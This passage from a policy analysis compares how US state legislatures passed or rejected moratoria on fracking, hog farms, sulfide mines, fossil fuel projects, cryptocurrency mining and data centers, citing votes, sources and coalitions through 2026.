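As October 2017 approached, legislators had to choose between permits, a longer pause and a ban. The House voted for a ban by 97 to 40 on March 10, with eight Republicans in favor. A ban faced more resistance in the Senate. Its president, Mike Miller, and the chair of the committee in charge, Joan Carter Conway, preferred to let voters in the western counties decide for themselves. Conway predicted that Hogan would veto a ban and that the Senate would lack the votes to override him.

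On the morning of March 17, Senator Douglas Peters disclosed that he would support the ban, becoming the 29th senator to do so, enough to override a veto. Within two hours, Governor Hogan called a press conference to endorse the ban, according to WYPR's *After Turn-Around by Governor, Maryland Poised to Outlaw Fracking* (2017), a radio commentary whose author also worked for an environmental group.

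Hogan gave other reasons, arguing that the environmental risks outweighed the benefits, that the legislature had blocked his strict rules, and that Miller's plan for a referendum might now allow fracking. Witte reports in *Maryland's GOP Governor Joins Dems For Ban On Fracking* that Hogan decided when he heard of Miller's plan that Friday. Miller's announcement and Peters's switch came on the same day, so the timing can't show which persuaded Hogan, but either way a veto was no longer much of a threat.

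The Maryland Petroleum Council called Hogan's decision premature in the American Petroleum Institute's *Ban on energy development would be a loss for Maryland families* (2017). Ten days later the Senate passed the ban by 36 to 10 (Maryland General Assembly, *Oil and Natural Gas*, 2017), though early reports, including DeSmog's *Maryland Passes Ban Bill, Will Become Third State to Block Fracking* (2017), gave the vote as 35 to 10. Hogan signed the ban on April 4, and it took effect on October 1, the day the pause ended.

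The industry had little left to defend in Maryland. Several companies had already abandoned their leases, and no application to frack was pending in 2017. Legislative analysts could not tell when, if ever, drilling would have begun without the ban.

### States with little or no gas

Vermont passed the first statewide ban in 2012, although it has no known gas reserves. In 2019, Washington passed a ban and Oregon passed a pause due to end on January 2, 2025. These votes count toward the base rate of adoption, but they are weak evidence of how a legislature treats an industry with something to lose. Casto suggests that legislators in states like these may see a ban as largely symbolic and spend their time on other things, which could explain why more of these states did not pass one.

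New Jersey's legislature voted for a permanent ban in 2011. Governor Chris Christie used a conditional veto, which lets the governor propose changes to a bill, to ask for a one-year pause instead while federal agencies finished their studies. The legislature accepted, and did not renew the pause when it expired in January 2013. Hardly anyone expected wells in New Jersey. Maryland's pause also had an end date, but the law there had ordered the state to prepare rules for drilling, so doing nothing might have led to permits.

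North Carolina moved in the opposite direction. Its old drilling laws effectively prohibited fracking. In 2012 a new Republican majority legalized it but withheld permits until the state had written rules, so the pause was part of a plan to open the state to drilling. Governor Beverly Perdue vetoed the bill, and the House overrode her by a single vote, which came from a Democrat who opposed fracking and had pressed the wrong button. The legislature lifted the pause in 2014, but companies still showed little interest.

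The lack of a fracking industry does not guarantee a ban. Florida had almost no fracking, and Governor Ron DeSantis called for a ban in 2019, but the legislature did not pass one. Supporters of a ban disagreed over whether it should also cover using acid to dissolve rock, a technique better suited to Florida's limestone.

### California and Colorado

Democrats controlled both chambers of California's legislature in 2013 and 2014, but moratorium bills failed in both years. In 2013 the Assembly voted down a bill to stop fracking while the state studied it. The legislature instead passed Senate Bill 4, which required permits, disclosure of chemicals and a scientific study but let fracking continue. A second moratorium bill reached the Senate floor in 2014 and fell a few votes short of the 21 it needed.

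The Western States Petroleum Association, the oil companies' trade group, led the opposition with support from business groups and construction unions. The unions probably mattered most to wavering Democrats, who could disregard an oil company more easily than the workers it employed. Senate Bill 4 also let those Democrats vote to regulate fracking more tightly without voting to stop it.

California later ended fracking in much the same way as New York. In 2021 Governor Gavin Newsom told state regulators to stop issuing fracking permits by 2024. Casto describes a moratorium followed by a ban due to start in October 2024, neither of which the legislature had passed. Most of California's oil comes from wells that don't use fracking, so the ban threatened only a small part of the industry.

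In Colorado, by contrast, a ban on fracking would stop most new wells. Governor John Hickenlooper, a Democrat and former petroleum geologist, opposed even local bans. In 2019 the legislature gave towns and counties more say over where companies could drill but did not halt drilling. A 2024 bill would have ended new oil and gas permits by 2030. Trade associations and business groups fought it, and it died in a Senate committee even though Democrats held both chambers.

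Texas and Oklahoma went further by acting against local bans. After voters in Denton, Texas, banned new fracked wells in their city in 2014, the Texas legislature prohibited such bans. Oklahoma's legislature passed a similar bill within days.

### Public opinion or the size of the industry?

Legislators may have been following their voters. *Public Perceptions of Hydraulic Fracturing in Three Marcellus Shale States* (Kromer, 2015) compares telephone surveys from three states above the same shale gas deposit.

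| | New York | Maryland | Pennsylvania |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support extracting shale gas in their state | 29% | 36% | 54% |
| Oppose it | 56% | 45% | 29% |
| Agree that drilling is a major risk to the state's water | 67% | 58% | 64% |
| Agree that the gas industry benefits at communities' expense | 72% | 60% | 69% |

Support for drilling was higher in Pennsylvania, which became one of the two states with the most fracking, than in New York and Maryland, which banned it. Interviewers surveyed New York and Pennsylvania in the spring of 2014, before New York's ban, and the Maryland survey followed in February 2015. The Maryland question used the word "fracking", which 57 percent of Marylanders considered negative. That wording may have lowered support there, but probably not by enough to explain the whole difference from Pennsylvania.

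The other answers fit less well. Pennsylvanians were at least as worried about their water as Marylanders and more likely to think that the industry gained at the expense of local communities, yet most of them wanted the drilling. Kromer notes that drilling had revived a sluggish energy economy in many rural parts of the state. If people support an industry because it already pays them or their neighbors, then their opinion partly results from the industry's size and is not a separate cause.

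Comparing three states can't show whether industry size or public opinion explains the outcomes, because support for fracking was highest in the one state with a large industry. California is a better test. Polls at the time found that more Californians opposed wider use of fracking than favored it, yet the legislature rejected a moratorium twice. We would expect that result from the size of the state's existing industry, but not from public opinion. Colorado and the seven adopters fit the same pattern. The main exception among states with little industry is Florida, which did not stop fracking.

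Gas reserves are a less reliable measure of what an industry has at stake. Casto points out that none of the five states with bans in 2024 had significant reserves, according to federal data. But New York's low figure is partly a result of its ban, because official proved reserves count only the gas that companies can expect to produce under existing conditions. New York gave up gas that companies had wanted enough to file dozens of applications.

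New York stopped fracking before the industry was established there. It stopped issuing permits in 2008, when it had received only three applications. Pennsylvania, which has the same shale, kept issuing them, and by 2014 it had thousands of shale wells, landowners collecting royalties and local governments sharing the fees that drillers paid. A moratorium there would have taken income away from people who already had it, whereas New York's landowners lost only money they had not yet received.

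## What other facilities have state legislatures paused?

Unlike the states that stopped fracking, North Carolina had a large industry at stake when its legislature paused new hog farms in 1997, since only Iowa produced more pork. In 1998, Wisconsin barred one type of metal mine until a company could show that similar mines had not polluted. In Virginia, four bills to stop new fossil fuel projects failed between 2018 and 2022.

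### North Carolina's new hog farms

The number of hogs in North Carolina grew from about 2.6 million in 1988 to more than 9 million in 1997. Vukina (2023), in *The 1997 Moratorium on Construction or Expansion of Swine Farms*, attributes the growth to a new kind of contract, under which a meat company owns the animals and a farmer supplies the land, the buildings and the manure disposal. Farmers usually kept the manure in a lagoon, an open pit where bacteria break it down, and then sprayed it on nearby fields.

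In June 1995 a lagoon in Onslow County burst during a storm and spilled more than 20 million gallons of waste into the New River. *What's That Smell?* (Hesting, 2025) reports that by the end of that year the legislature had restricted where farmers could put new hog houses and lagoons. The moratorium didn't come until two years after the spill, so the spill can't be the whole explanation.

Golf course owners were a second source of pressure. Representative Richard Morgan, a Republican who usually sided with business, came from Moore County, home of the Pinehurst golf resorts. The Western Producer's *U.S. golfers take swing at expanding pork industry* (1997) reported that course owners there were angry about the prospect of a new hog barn. In February 1997, Morgan introduced a bill to keep hog farms farther from their neighbors.

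Cindy Watson, a Republican who cosponsored the North Carolina General Assembly's *House Bill 85* (1997) with Morgan, took a bigger political risk because she was from Duplin County, where hogs were the biggest business. According to the JFK Library's *Cindy Watson* (2004), residents in the Alliance for a Responsible Swine Industry had told her that waste from the farms was contaminating wells and giving children asthma. Don Webb, a former hog farmer, led the group. In a 2004 speech, Watson recalled that the moratorium began as her amendment for a one-year pause.

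By April, the moratorium in Morgan's bill covered only inland counties with fewer than 75,000 residents and more than $150 million in tourism spending, as Saita (1997) reported in *Owens Will Oppose Farm Restrictions if Coastal Counties Are Not Protected*. The drafters presumably had Moore County in mind. Officials on the coast feared that hog companies would move there instead, a problem known as leakage. This fear led to a wider pause, although opponents of moratoria often cite leakage as a reason not to have one. Marc Basnight, who led the state Senate, refused to support any moratorium that left out part of the state. The same week, Governor Jim Hunt proposed a two-year pause on new hog farms.

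Two weeks earlier, Democracy North Carolina (1997) had described Hunt as reportedly favoring only further study. *Can Fish Survive in a Pork Barrel?* (1997), an article in the animal-protection newspaper Animal People, presented the governor's pause as a compromise with Morgan, whose bill would have tripled hog farms' required distance from neighbors and let counties zone new farms. If that is right, Hunt used a temporary pause as the milder option, much as California's legislators had done with their nuclear bills in 1976. The legislature adopted both the pause and the county zoning powers.

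The industry fought hard. Its supporters rallied in Raleigh for a week, and Hog Slats, a company that built hog barns, warned that it would have to lay off many of its 650 workers, according to WRAL's *Hog Barn Builders Unhappy with Hunt* (1997). Pork interests had also given more than $420,000 to state candidates in the 1996 elections, including $119,000 to Hunt, according to Democracy North Carolina. But by the spring of 1997 the money had become an embarrassment, and at least ten legislators returned their contributions.

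The legislature gave the bill final approval on August 26, 1997, and Hunt signed it at 1:45 the next afternoon. The exact time turned out to matter, because the state had approved two hog farms that morning and the law exempted anyone who already had a permit. The North Carolina Department of Justice's *Moratorium on Construction or Expansion of Swine Farms* (1997) concluded that both farms could go ahead. (Vukina dates the law to March 1997, probably because the pause applied retroactively from March 1. The JFK Library's date of 1998 is also wrong.)

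### The exemptions

The pause had a sunset date of March 1, 1999. Its stated purposes were to give counties time to adopt zoning rules, researchers time to finish their studies, and the legislature time to act on the results. The text, which the North Carolina General Assembly's *Session Law 1998-188* (1998) reprints with its first amendments, exempted several kinds of project:

- repairs, and replacements that added no hogs;
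- expansion up to the number of hogs that a farm's registered waste system could already handle;
- farms for which the owner had laid a foundation, signed a construction contract or spent part of an approved loan before March 1997;
- new farms with an approved waste system that did not use a lagoon.

These exemptions protected people who had already put money into a farm. They did not apply in the inland tourism counties that Morgan's bill had singled out, where the law imposed a separate pause backdated to January 1997. The law therefore gave Morgan a stricter rule for counties like his own and Basnight a statewide pause.

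By 2007, farmers had used the exemptions to build 73 new hog farms, expand 25 and reopen four, state regulators told a Raleigh newspaper. The Pig Site's *Despite Moratorium, More Hog Farms Built in North Carolina* (2007) reports that these farms added 500,000 hogs and that most of them used lagoons. Vukina therefore overstates in saying that the number and size of the state's hog farms have not changed since 1997. Still, 500,000 hogs is an increase of only about 5 percent in ten years, and the hog population had more than tripled in the decade before.

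### From a two-year pause to a permanent ban

The legislature extended the pause in 1998, 1999, 2001 and 2003, with the last extension running until September 2007. The North Carolina Pork Council opposed an early extension, complaining in WRAL's *Environmental Group Wants Lawmakers to Extend Hog Farm Moratorium* that no alternative to lagoons was ready for farms to use. Legislators who wanted to wait for better technology could use the same point to argue for extending the pause.

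The search for alternatives then prolonged the pause. In 2000, Smithfield Foods and Premium Standard Farms, two of the largest pork companies, agreed with the state's attorney general to help pay for new waste systems. Skirble, a Voice of America reporter, put the value of the agreement at $17.3 million and counted 16 demonstration projects. When the North Carolina General Assembly extended the pause in *Session Law 2003-266* (2003), its main stated reason was that researchers had not finished evaluating these systems. The pause, which began partly to allow time for studies, lasted ten years, largely because the studies took longer than legislators had expected and new ones followed.

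Opposition in the legislature declined over the same period. The House voted 93 to 19 for an extension in 2001 and 102 to 9 for another in 2003.

One reason may be that the pause had become valuable to existing hog farmers and companies. Vukina explains that nobody could enter the industry without a permit and the state had stopped issuing most new ones, so existing farmers held scarce permits that they had received for free. Companies with farms in the state also faced fewer new competitors. The number of firms contracting with North Carolina hog farmers fell from 22 in 1994 to nine in 2010. Vukina attributes much of this decline to the moratorium, though the industry was also consolidating nationally and the data for North Carolina are imperfect. Vukina adds that with fewer companies to deal with, farmers later had less bargaining power and lost some of what they had gained.

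In July 2007 both chambers voted unanimously, 108 to 0 in the House and 48 to 0 in the Senate, to ban new lagoons permanently. The pause on new hog farms ended, but the new law set environmental standards that no new lagoon could meet. Hesting writes that the legislature made the moratorium permanent, whereas The Pig Site's *Hog lagoon phase-out nearing final NC approval* (2007) reports that legislators let it expire, and both are partly right. Under the law's strict permit rule, a company can still build a hog farm with a cleaner waste system, though Mike Williams, the scientist in charge of the evaluations, had told Skirble that such systems would probably cost more than lagoons.

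North Carolina's legislators agreed unanimously to stop new lagoons, but they let farmers keep the ones they had. A 2023 bill would have threatened working farms by making them close their existing lagoons by September 2027. It died in the House Rules Committee.

Watson lost her seat to a hog farmer in the 1998 Republican primary by fewer than 20 votes. The JFK Library describes an industry group called Farmers for Fairness as a response to her legislation, but the $1.4 million in spending it reports for the group dates from June 1996 to May 1997, before the law passed, so the industry was evidently campaigning well before there was a moratorium. In Oklahoma, State Senator Paul Muegge sponsored tough rules for hog farms in 1998 and won re-election that year by 67 votes. Both races were too close to show whether regulating hog farms was a losing position in farm country, but they do show that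 the industry could make it politically risky.

### Wisconsin's sulfide mines

Wisconsin passed its law in response to a single project, a zinc and copper mine that Exxon and Rio Algom, a Canadian mining company, wanted to dig near Crandon, beside the Wolf River. The metals there are mixed with sulfide minerals, which produce sulfuric acid when exposed to air and water. The acid can carry heavy metals into streams. The site was a mile upstream from the wild rice beds of the Mole Lake Chippewa, and the region's tourism depended on the river, according to Urban Milwaukee's *This Week in History* (2012).

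A first moratorium bill failed in 1996. Senator Kevin Shibilski and 11 other senators introduced another in January 1997, with Spencer Black as the lead sponsor in the Assembly. Under the law that resulted, the Wisconsin Legislature's *1997 Wisconsin Act 171* (1998), the state could not permit a sulfide mine until it had verified two things:

- that a mine in similar rock in the United States or Canada had operated for at least 10 years without polluting groundwater or surface water;
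- that such a mine had been closed for at least 10 years without polluting them.

The law counted any violation of an environmental law as pollution, even if the company had settled the case without admitting fault. An applicant also could not rely on a mine whose owner had gone out of business and left nobody liable for its contamination.

The mining bill was a conditional moratorium, like the nuclear laws that stay in force until there is a waste repository. Mining companies were telling the public that they could mine safely. Al Gedicks, a sociologist who has written in support of campaigns against mining, told Urban Milwaukee that the bill took the industry "at its word" and required proof. Legislators could therefore vote for the bill without opposing mining.

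But the Wisconsin law was harsher than the nuclear moratoria in one respect. It applied to every permit application regardless of filing date, so Exxon could not avoid it by having started early. The bill's purpose was to stop Exxon's Crandon project, so the legislature could hardly have included an exemption like North Carolina's, which spared farmers who had already signed a contract or laid a foundation.

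An unusually broad coalition backed the bill, including five Native American tribes, sportfishing groups, student organizations, labor unions and nearly all of the state's environmental groups. Gedicks recalled that some of them had been enemies in the 1980s. Speakers for the campaign visited 30 towns along the Wolf and Wisconsin rivers in under two weeks. The mining industry and its supporters spent about a million dollars lobbying against the bill, and Exxon, Rio Algom and the state's main business association had given money to politicians.

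The bill was more controversial than the final votes make it look. The Senate passed it by 29 to 3 in March 1997 and, according to the Sierra Club's *History and background*, the Assembly passed it by 91 to 6 in January 1998. The votes on amendments were much closer. The Wisconsin Legislature's journal for March 11, 1997, records that senators adopted an amendment from Senator Welch by 17 to 15, over the objections of most of the bill's sponsors. Of the 17 senators who supported the amendment, 14 then voted for the bill. In the Assembly, Black lost two votes on amendments, by 52 to 46 and 55 to 43.

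The bill went back to the Senate in February 1998, where Shibilski and two colleagues proposed to revise one of the Assembly's amendments. A motion to reject their proposal failed 15 to 17. After a recess and a further change, the Senate adopted the proposal 27 to 5. Isthmus, a Madison newspaper, probably took its count of five senators against the law from this vote. Many legislators were evidently willing to change the bill in ways its sponsors disliked, but few wanted to be seen voting against it.

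Governor Tommy Thompson, a Republican whose administration included a former Exxon lobbyist, signed the bill on the banks of the Wolf River on Earth Day, April 22, 1998. He was up for re-election that November, and both chambers had passed the bill with more than the two-thirds majority needed to override a veto.

The state's environmental agency later made the law easier to satisfy by letting a company cite one mine for the operating test and a different mine for the closure test. Even so, no company had met both tests by 2012. The Crandon project ended in 2003, when two of the tribes took over the site.

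Republicans repealed the law in the 2017 legislative session, arguing that mines would bring jobs to northern Wisconsin. Scott Walker, who had voted for the law as a member of the Assembly, was now governor. The Ho-Chunk, Oneida and Menominee nations opposed the repeal. In the debate, Hutton, a Republican legislator, argued that if the law was supposed to allow sulfide mining with safeguards, it had been "an abysmal failure", according to WisPolitics' *Mining bill passes with key amendment to win support from GOP senators*. Hutton had a point, since the condition had worked as a ban for nearly two decades. The law's defenders could reply that no mine had met the test because the industry's promises were false.

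In 2025, ten Democratic senators introduced a bill that would apparently have restored the law. Two of them, Robert Wirch and Tim Carpenter, had also sponsored the original. The bill failed, according to *WI SB623* (2025), a page on the legislation-tracking service PRIA.

### Fossil fuel projects in Virginia and Vermont

Some Virginia Democrats tried to stop a whole sector, rather than one kind of facility as the hog and mining laws each did. Their bills would have ended state approval of new coal and gas power plants, along with pipelines, refineries and export terminals for fossil fuels. The projects at stake included the Atlantic Coast Pipeline, a contested natural gas line.

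The first bill, in 2018, had two sponsors and died in committee. The 2019 version, House Bill 1635, would have started the moratorium in 2021 and required utilities to sell only clean electricity from 2036. The House Commerce and Labor Committee approved it 9 to 7 (Holter, *Virginia should be fossil fuel free by 2036 say lawmakers*, 2019), but on January 31 the full House voted 86 to 12 against advancing it to a final vote (LegiScan, *VA HB1635*, 2019).

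Republicans held only 51 of the 100 seats, so at least 35 of the 86 votes against the bill came from Democrats. Danica Roem, one of those Democrats, told Utility Dive that the bill might have passed with certain amendments, including one to remove the moratorium. The bill's supporters had rejected these amendments or failed to get them adopted before the floor vote. Roem's account suggests the moratorium was a bigger obstacle than the clean electricity target. But a Republican House might have rejected a target of 100 percent clean electricity in any form.

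The next attempt is a better test of whether Republican control was the problem, because Democrats had won both chambers in November 2019. Twelve Democrats sponsored a new version of the moratorium as part of a state Green New Deal, but it never left the House Appropriations Committee, according to LegiScan's *VA HB77* (2020). In January 2022, after Republicans had retaken the House and the governorship, Delegate Kaye Kory introduced a bill to halt new pipelines and gas plants from 2023. Food & Water Watch promoted the bill in *Virginia Delegate Introduces Fossil Fuel Moratorium Legislation* (2022), but it did not become law.

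Vermont's legislature, which had banned fracking in 2012, also declined to ban new fossil fuel infrastructure. A 2019 bill to do so died in a House committee, according to LegiScan's *VT H0051* (2019). Many Vermonters heat their homes with oil, propane or natural gas, so the bill could have affected them in a way the fracking ban did not.

### Allies outside the environmental movement

Both successful moratoria had supporters whom a rural or Republican legislator could not easily dismiss as environmental activists. They were neighbors of hog farms and owners of golf resorts in North Carolina, and anglers, tribes and union members in Wisconsin. In California, by contrast, construction unions helped defeat a fracking moratorium. Farmers were divided in North Carolina, where a former hog farmer led the residents' group and the industry campaigned under the name Farmers for Fairness.

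The Virginia bills had sponsors from only one party, and most of that party's delegates voted against the 2019 version. A broader coalition might have helped, but the bills also threatened far more businesses than a pause on hog farms or sulfide mines did.

| Measure | What set it off | Form and dates | Recorded votes | Allies beyond environmental groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North Carolina, new hog farms | The 1995 spill, then a possible hog barn near golf courses | Pause with a sunset date, 1997 to 2007, then a ban on new lagoons | Extensions: House 93–19 (2001) and 102–9 (2003). Ban: House 108–0, Senate 48–0 | Rural residents, a former hog farmer, golf resorts |
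| North Carolina, existing hog lagoons | Continuing concern about pollution | Closure by September 2027; failed in 2023 | None; died in committee | None identified |
| Wisconsin, sulfide mines | The proposed Crandon mine | Conditional moratorium, 1998 until its repeal in the 2017 session | Senate 29–3, Assembly 91–6 | Tribes, sportfishing groups, unions, students |
| Virginia, fossil fuel projects | Climate change and planned gas pipelines | Moratorium with no sunset date; failed in 2018, 2019, 2020 and 2022 | House 12–86 (2019) | None identified |
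| Vermont, fossil fuel infrastructure | Climate change | Ban; failed in the 2019–2020 session | None; died in committee | None identified |

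## How have pauses on cryptocurrency mining and data centers fared?

In 2022 New York became the first state to pause a kind of computing facility when it stopped issuing air permits to some power plants that mine cryptocurrency. In 2026, legislators in 14 states introduced bills to pause data centers. None of the bills had become law by early December, although the governors of New York and Texas had paused permits by order.

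### New York's pause on cryptocurrency mining

Bitcoin and some other cryptocurrencies rely on proof of work, a system in which computers compete to solve a puzzle for the right to record the next transactions and collect a reward. Miners who want to win more often have to run more machines, so electricity is one of their largest costs. Greenidge Generation used its gas-fired power plant on Seneca Lake to power its own mining computers. Environmental groups feared that the owners of other fossil fuel plants would do the same.

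New York's first bill, in 2021, sought a three-year pause. The state Senate passed a version of it, but the Assembly did not. The 2022 bill sought a two-year pause. The Assembly approved it in April and the Senate in June, according to Blockworks' *New York Passes Bill Restricting Carbon-fueled Crypto Mining Operations* and The Block's *New York Governor Hochul signs moratorium on proof-of-work mining* (2022).

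The statement of purpose quoted by the law firm Baker McKenzie limits the law to power plants that burn carbon-based fuel and supply a miner "behind the meter", meaning directly rather than through the public grid. Fortune's *New York bans new crypto mining power plants* (2022) explains that the state could not issue such a plant a new or renewed air permit for proof-of-work mining. Miners who bought electricity from the grid could still expand.

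Supporters presented the bill as a way to cut carbon emissions. The industry argued that mining companies and their jobs would move to other states. Governor Kathy Hochul held the bill for nearly six months while the industry lobbied against it, and signed it on November 22, 2022. She had won election two weeks earlier, and FTX, a large cryptocurrency exchange, had gone bankrupt that month. Beattie (2022), reporting for S&P Global, wrote that the bankruptcy had made people more aware of the risks of cryptocurrency. Either event could have made the bill easier to sign, but they happened too close together to separate their effects.

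The law also required the state's environmental agency to study the effects of mining by November 2023. The agency had still not finished in October 2024, according to Earthjustice's *New York State Cryptomining Moratorium Expires in One Month* (2024), a release from an environmental law group that had supported the pause. In North Carolina, unfinished studies had given legislators a reason to extend the hog farm pause for years. New York's legislators had the same reason to extend the mining pause but let it expire on November 22, 2024.

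### Maine's veto

Maine's bill, LD 307, would have paused data centers of more than 20 megawatts until November 2027. The House passed it 79 to 62 and the Senate 21 to 13. No legislature had passed a statewide data center moratorium before.

Maine's Democratic governor, Janet Mills, vetoed the moratorium bill on April 24, 2026, because it did not exempt the project at the former mill in Jay. Democrats also controlled both chambers of the legislature. The town had struggled since the mill closed (Fortune, 2026), and the bill would have blocked a project that the town wanted.

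The House then voted 72 to 65 to override her veto, 20 votes short of two-thirds. The failure was predictable, since neither chamber had passed the bill by two-thirds. Maine's supporters needed the governor's signature because, unlike the Maryland legislators who banned fracking, they didn't have enough votes to override a veto.

### New York's bill

In March 2026, more than 100 community, environmental and faith groups asked New York's leaders for a moratorium on new data centers, according to Food & Water Watch's *100+ New York Groups Call for Passage of Data Center Moratorium Bill* (2026). Food & Water Watch had itself proposed a three-year pause.

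Legislators introduced the bill that passed as a late replacement on the night of Monday, June 1, and approved it that Thursday. *New York Assembly Approves One Year Pause on Large Data Centers* (Casper, 2026) reports that it combined parts of at least four bills by Senator Kristen Gonzalez, who chairs the Senate's technology committee. Carl Heastie, the speaker of the Assembly, called it a compromise with advocates of a three-year ban, according to WAMC's *New York to adopt nation-first moratorium on data centers* (2026). Some lists still give the number of the earlier bill, S9144, but the Senate bill that legislators moved in June was S10642, and the Assembly's A11560 replaced it on the day of the vote, according to LegiScan's *Legislative Research*.

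Democrats, who controlled both chambers, acknowledged a need to address voters' concerns before the November election, according to Bloomberg Government's *New York Lawmakers on Track to Halt Data Center Construction*. The bill passed the Senate 44 to 16 and the Assembly 102 to 39, just above the 42 and 100 votes needed to override a veto.

Besides the one-year pause, the bill contained permanent rules that would put large data centers in a separate class of electricity customer, set energy efficiency goals, and require benefits for the towns that host them. It would also require developers to pay prevailing wages, run apprenticeships and use American iron and steel, according to Best Law Firms' *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium* (2026).

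The wage and apprenticeship rules may have limited opposition from construction unions, though they did not prevent it. Ed Nadeau, president of the New York State Pipe Trades Association, opposed only the freeze. He said his members had trained for years to build and maintain data centers, according to Inside Climate News' *New York State Gets One Step Closer to a Data Center Moratorium*. The Business Council, which had also opposed the 2010 fracking pause, objected to much more of the bill and called its mandates "expansive and unworkable".

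### Hochul's order

Hochul had said that municipalities should make decisions about data centers, so supporters were unsure whether she would sign the bill. On July 13 a coalition urged her to sign immediately, in a letter that Food & Water Watch (2026) published. The next day she issued Executive Order 62 instead, without signing or vetoing the bill. Foley & Lardner report that attorneys compared this to her handling of New York City's congestion pricing in 2024, when she also used executive action to change a policy that the legislature had passed.

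| | Legislature's bill | Executive Order 62 |
|---|---|---|
| Size of data center | 20 megawatts | 50 megawatts |
| What stops | Siting, construction and the start of operations | The state environmental agency's work on incomplete permit applications |
| Local permits | The pause on siting and construction applies statewide | Towns may continue to issue them |
| Length | One year, or longer if the pause must wait for the study | Until the state finishes an environmental impact statement |
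| Lasting rules | Electricity rates, efficiency, wages and community benefits | Agencies study the issues and propose rules |
| Who can end it early | The legislature and governor together | The governor |

The order also exempts data centers used mainly for manufacturing, research, education or medical care, according to the law firm Beveridge & Diamond's summary, *New York Enacts First Statewide Moratorium on Data Centers* (2026). Hospitals and universities can therefore keep building such data centers, which removes some opponents that a rule based on size alone might create.

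The higher threshold probably matters less than it seems. Five New York projects that the Rockefeller Institute of Government described in June would each draw between 180 and 635 megawatts, well above both limits. At the end of 2025, the state's grid operator had 48 large projects waiting for a connection, though a few may not be data centers. Their combined demand was about 12,000 megawatts, an average of roughly 250 megawatts. Few developers seem to have planned anything between 20 and 50 megawatts, although some could now shrink a project to fit under the limit.

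The exemption for complete applications matters more for any project that had already filed its paperwork. The legislature's version would have stopped even a data center that was ready to start operating. Eric Wood of the New York Public Interest Research Group, a nonprofit that supported the bill, told Inside Climate News (*New York Becomes First State in the Nation*) that the order was "halfway" between the technology industry and Hochul's constituents.

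Jones Day's *New York Enacts First Statewide Data Center Moratorium* (2026) points out that the order does not hold the state to the one year Hochul expects. In November, Senator Gonzalez filed comments on the draft scope, which only sets out what the impact statement will cover. The state still has to write and publish the statement. New York missed its deadline for the cryptocurrency study and took more than six years to review fracking, so the data center pause could easily outlast July 2027. Unlike the cryptocurrency pause, it does not lapse if the study is late.

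The bill had still not reached Hochul in early December. Gonzalez and other supporters rallied for it on December 2. Once the legislature delivers it, Hochul will have 10 days to sign it, veto it, or sign it in exchange for a chapter amendment, according to Greenberg Traurig's *New York Legislature Passes Data Center Moratorium Bill, Awaits Governor’s Approval*. A chapter amendment is a second bill that changes the first, on terms the governor and legislative leaders settle before she signs. Gonzalez said during the debate that she expected chapter amendments. Hochul could use them to bring the bill's pause closer to the one in her order, for instance by raising the threshold to 50 megawatts.

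### Bills that stalled

The Rockefeller Institute of Government found moratorium bills in 12 other states. As of June 8, 2026, all were listed as introduced and none had passed. Most of those legislatures had finished their regular sessions by then.

| State | Party control in 2026 | Threshold | How long the pause would last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Georgia | Republican | None given | Until December 2028 |
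| Maryland | Democratic | None given | No end date |
| Michigan | Divided | None given | Until April 2027 |
| Minnesota | Divided | 100 megawatts | Until regulators report, and at least July 2027 |
| New Hampshire | Republican | None given | One year |
| Oklahoma | Republican | 100 megawatts | Until November 2029 |
| Pennsylvania | Divided | 25 megawatts | Three years |
| South Carolina | Republican | 5 megawatts | Until the legislature adopts an oversight law |
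| South Dakota | Republican | 50 megawatts | Until June 2027 |
| Vermont | Divided | 100 megawatts | Until 2030 |
| Virginia | Democratic | 1 megawatt | Until utilities meet all connection requests, or July 2028 |
| Wisconsin | Divided | 100 megawatts | Until the state meets certain conditions |

"Divided" means that neither party held the governorship and both chambers.

The Maryland bill would have barred construction unless the legislature passed a law on pairing data centers with power plants, according to The Star's *A dozen US states weigh data center curbs; Maine governor vetoes bill* (2026). Wisconsin's bill was the broadest in one respect, because it would have stopped data centers that were already operating.

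Some bills did not pass despite their modest terms. Bills in four states had thresholds of 100 megawatts, which would have exempted all but the largest projects, while the bills that passed in Maine and New York had thresholds of 20 megawatts. New Hampshire's bill would have imposed a pause of only one year. Some of these bills may have been introduced mainly to draw attention to an issue, in which case their terms would have had little effect on whether they passed.

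Party control fits the results somewhat better. No Republican or divided legislature passed a moratorium, and Maine and New York were two of only four states on the full list where Democrats held the governorship and both chambers. But the other two, Maryland and Virginia, did not pass one. Unified control also did not guarantee a signature, since Governors Mills and Hochul were both Democrats.

Vermont's H.727, which was vetoed, was probably a bill to regulate data centers, although one report counts it as a moratorium. Vermont legislators introduced a different bill, S.205, as a moratorium, combining an impact study with a pause until 2030. The Rockefeller Institute lists S.205 but not H.727. In mid-July, Inside Climate News still named Maine's moratorium as the first to pass a legislature and mentioned only New York's after it. Counting H.727 as a third would be a mistake without better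 evidence.

### Why the largest markets did not pass a bill

Data centers in Virginia had 11,275 megawatts in operation at the end of 2025, about 17 times the 657 megawatts in the New York and New Jersey market, according to figures from the real estate firm Cushman & Wakefield cited by Inside Climate News. Inside Climate News also lists Portland, Columbus and Phoenix as big markets. The Rockefeller Institute found no moratorium bill in Oregon, Ohio or Arizona.

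A pause would cost more in a state like Virginia. Loudoun County, which has many of the state's data centers, relies heavily on tax revenue from them, and contractors and electricians there have steady work building more. Legislatures in Colorado and California similarly protected fracking, an industry that already employed their voters.

Virginia's bill also made few concessions. Its 1-megawatt threshold would have covered small data centers as well as hyperscale ones, so a bank or an internet provider might have had as much reason to object as Amazon. The pause could have ended if utilities met every outstanding connection request, but that could take years in the country's busiest market. Democrats controlled the state in 2026, so Republican opposition cannot explain why the bill failed.

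In Georgia, Republicans controlled both chambers and the governorship, and Atlanta was a fast-growing data center market. The state had at least two moratorium bills. One would have stopped counties and cities from issuing permits until December 2028. The other, HB 1012, would have imposed a pause until March 2027 and exempted approvals issued before July 2026. Even this milder bill did not pass, which suggests its details were not the main obstacle.

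These explanations for Virginia and Georgia are inferences, since bills that die in committee leave little evidence of who stopped them. Washington State's case is better documented. *Ferguson Backs Data Center Regulations, Advocates Push Moratorium* (Sundberg, 2026) recounts the defeat of HB 2515, a bill that would only have regulated data centers. It failed in the Senate after intense lobbying by companies such as Amazon and Microsoft, which are both headquartered in the state. A moratorium would presumably have faced at least as much resistance.

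Industry size cannot fully explain why bills stalled either, because they also stalled in New Hampshire, South Dakota and Vermont, which have small data center industries. Most bills of any kind fail, and the moratorium was a new idea in most of these states.

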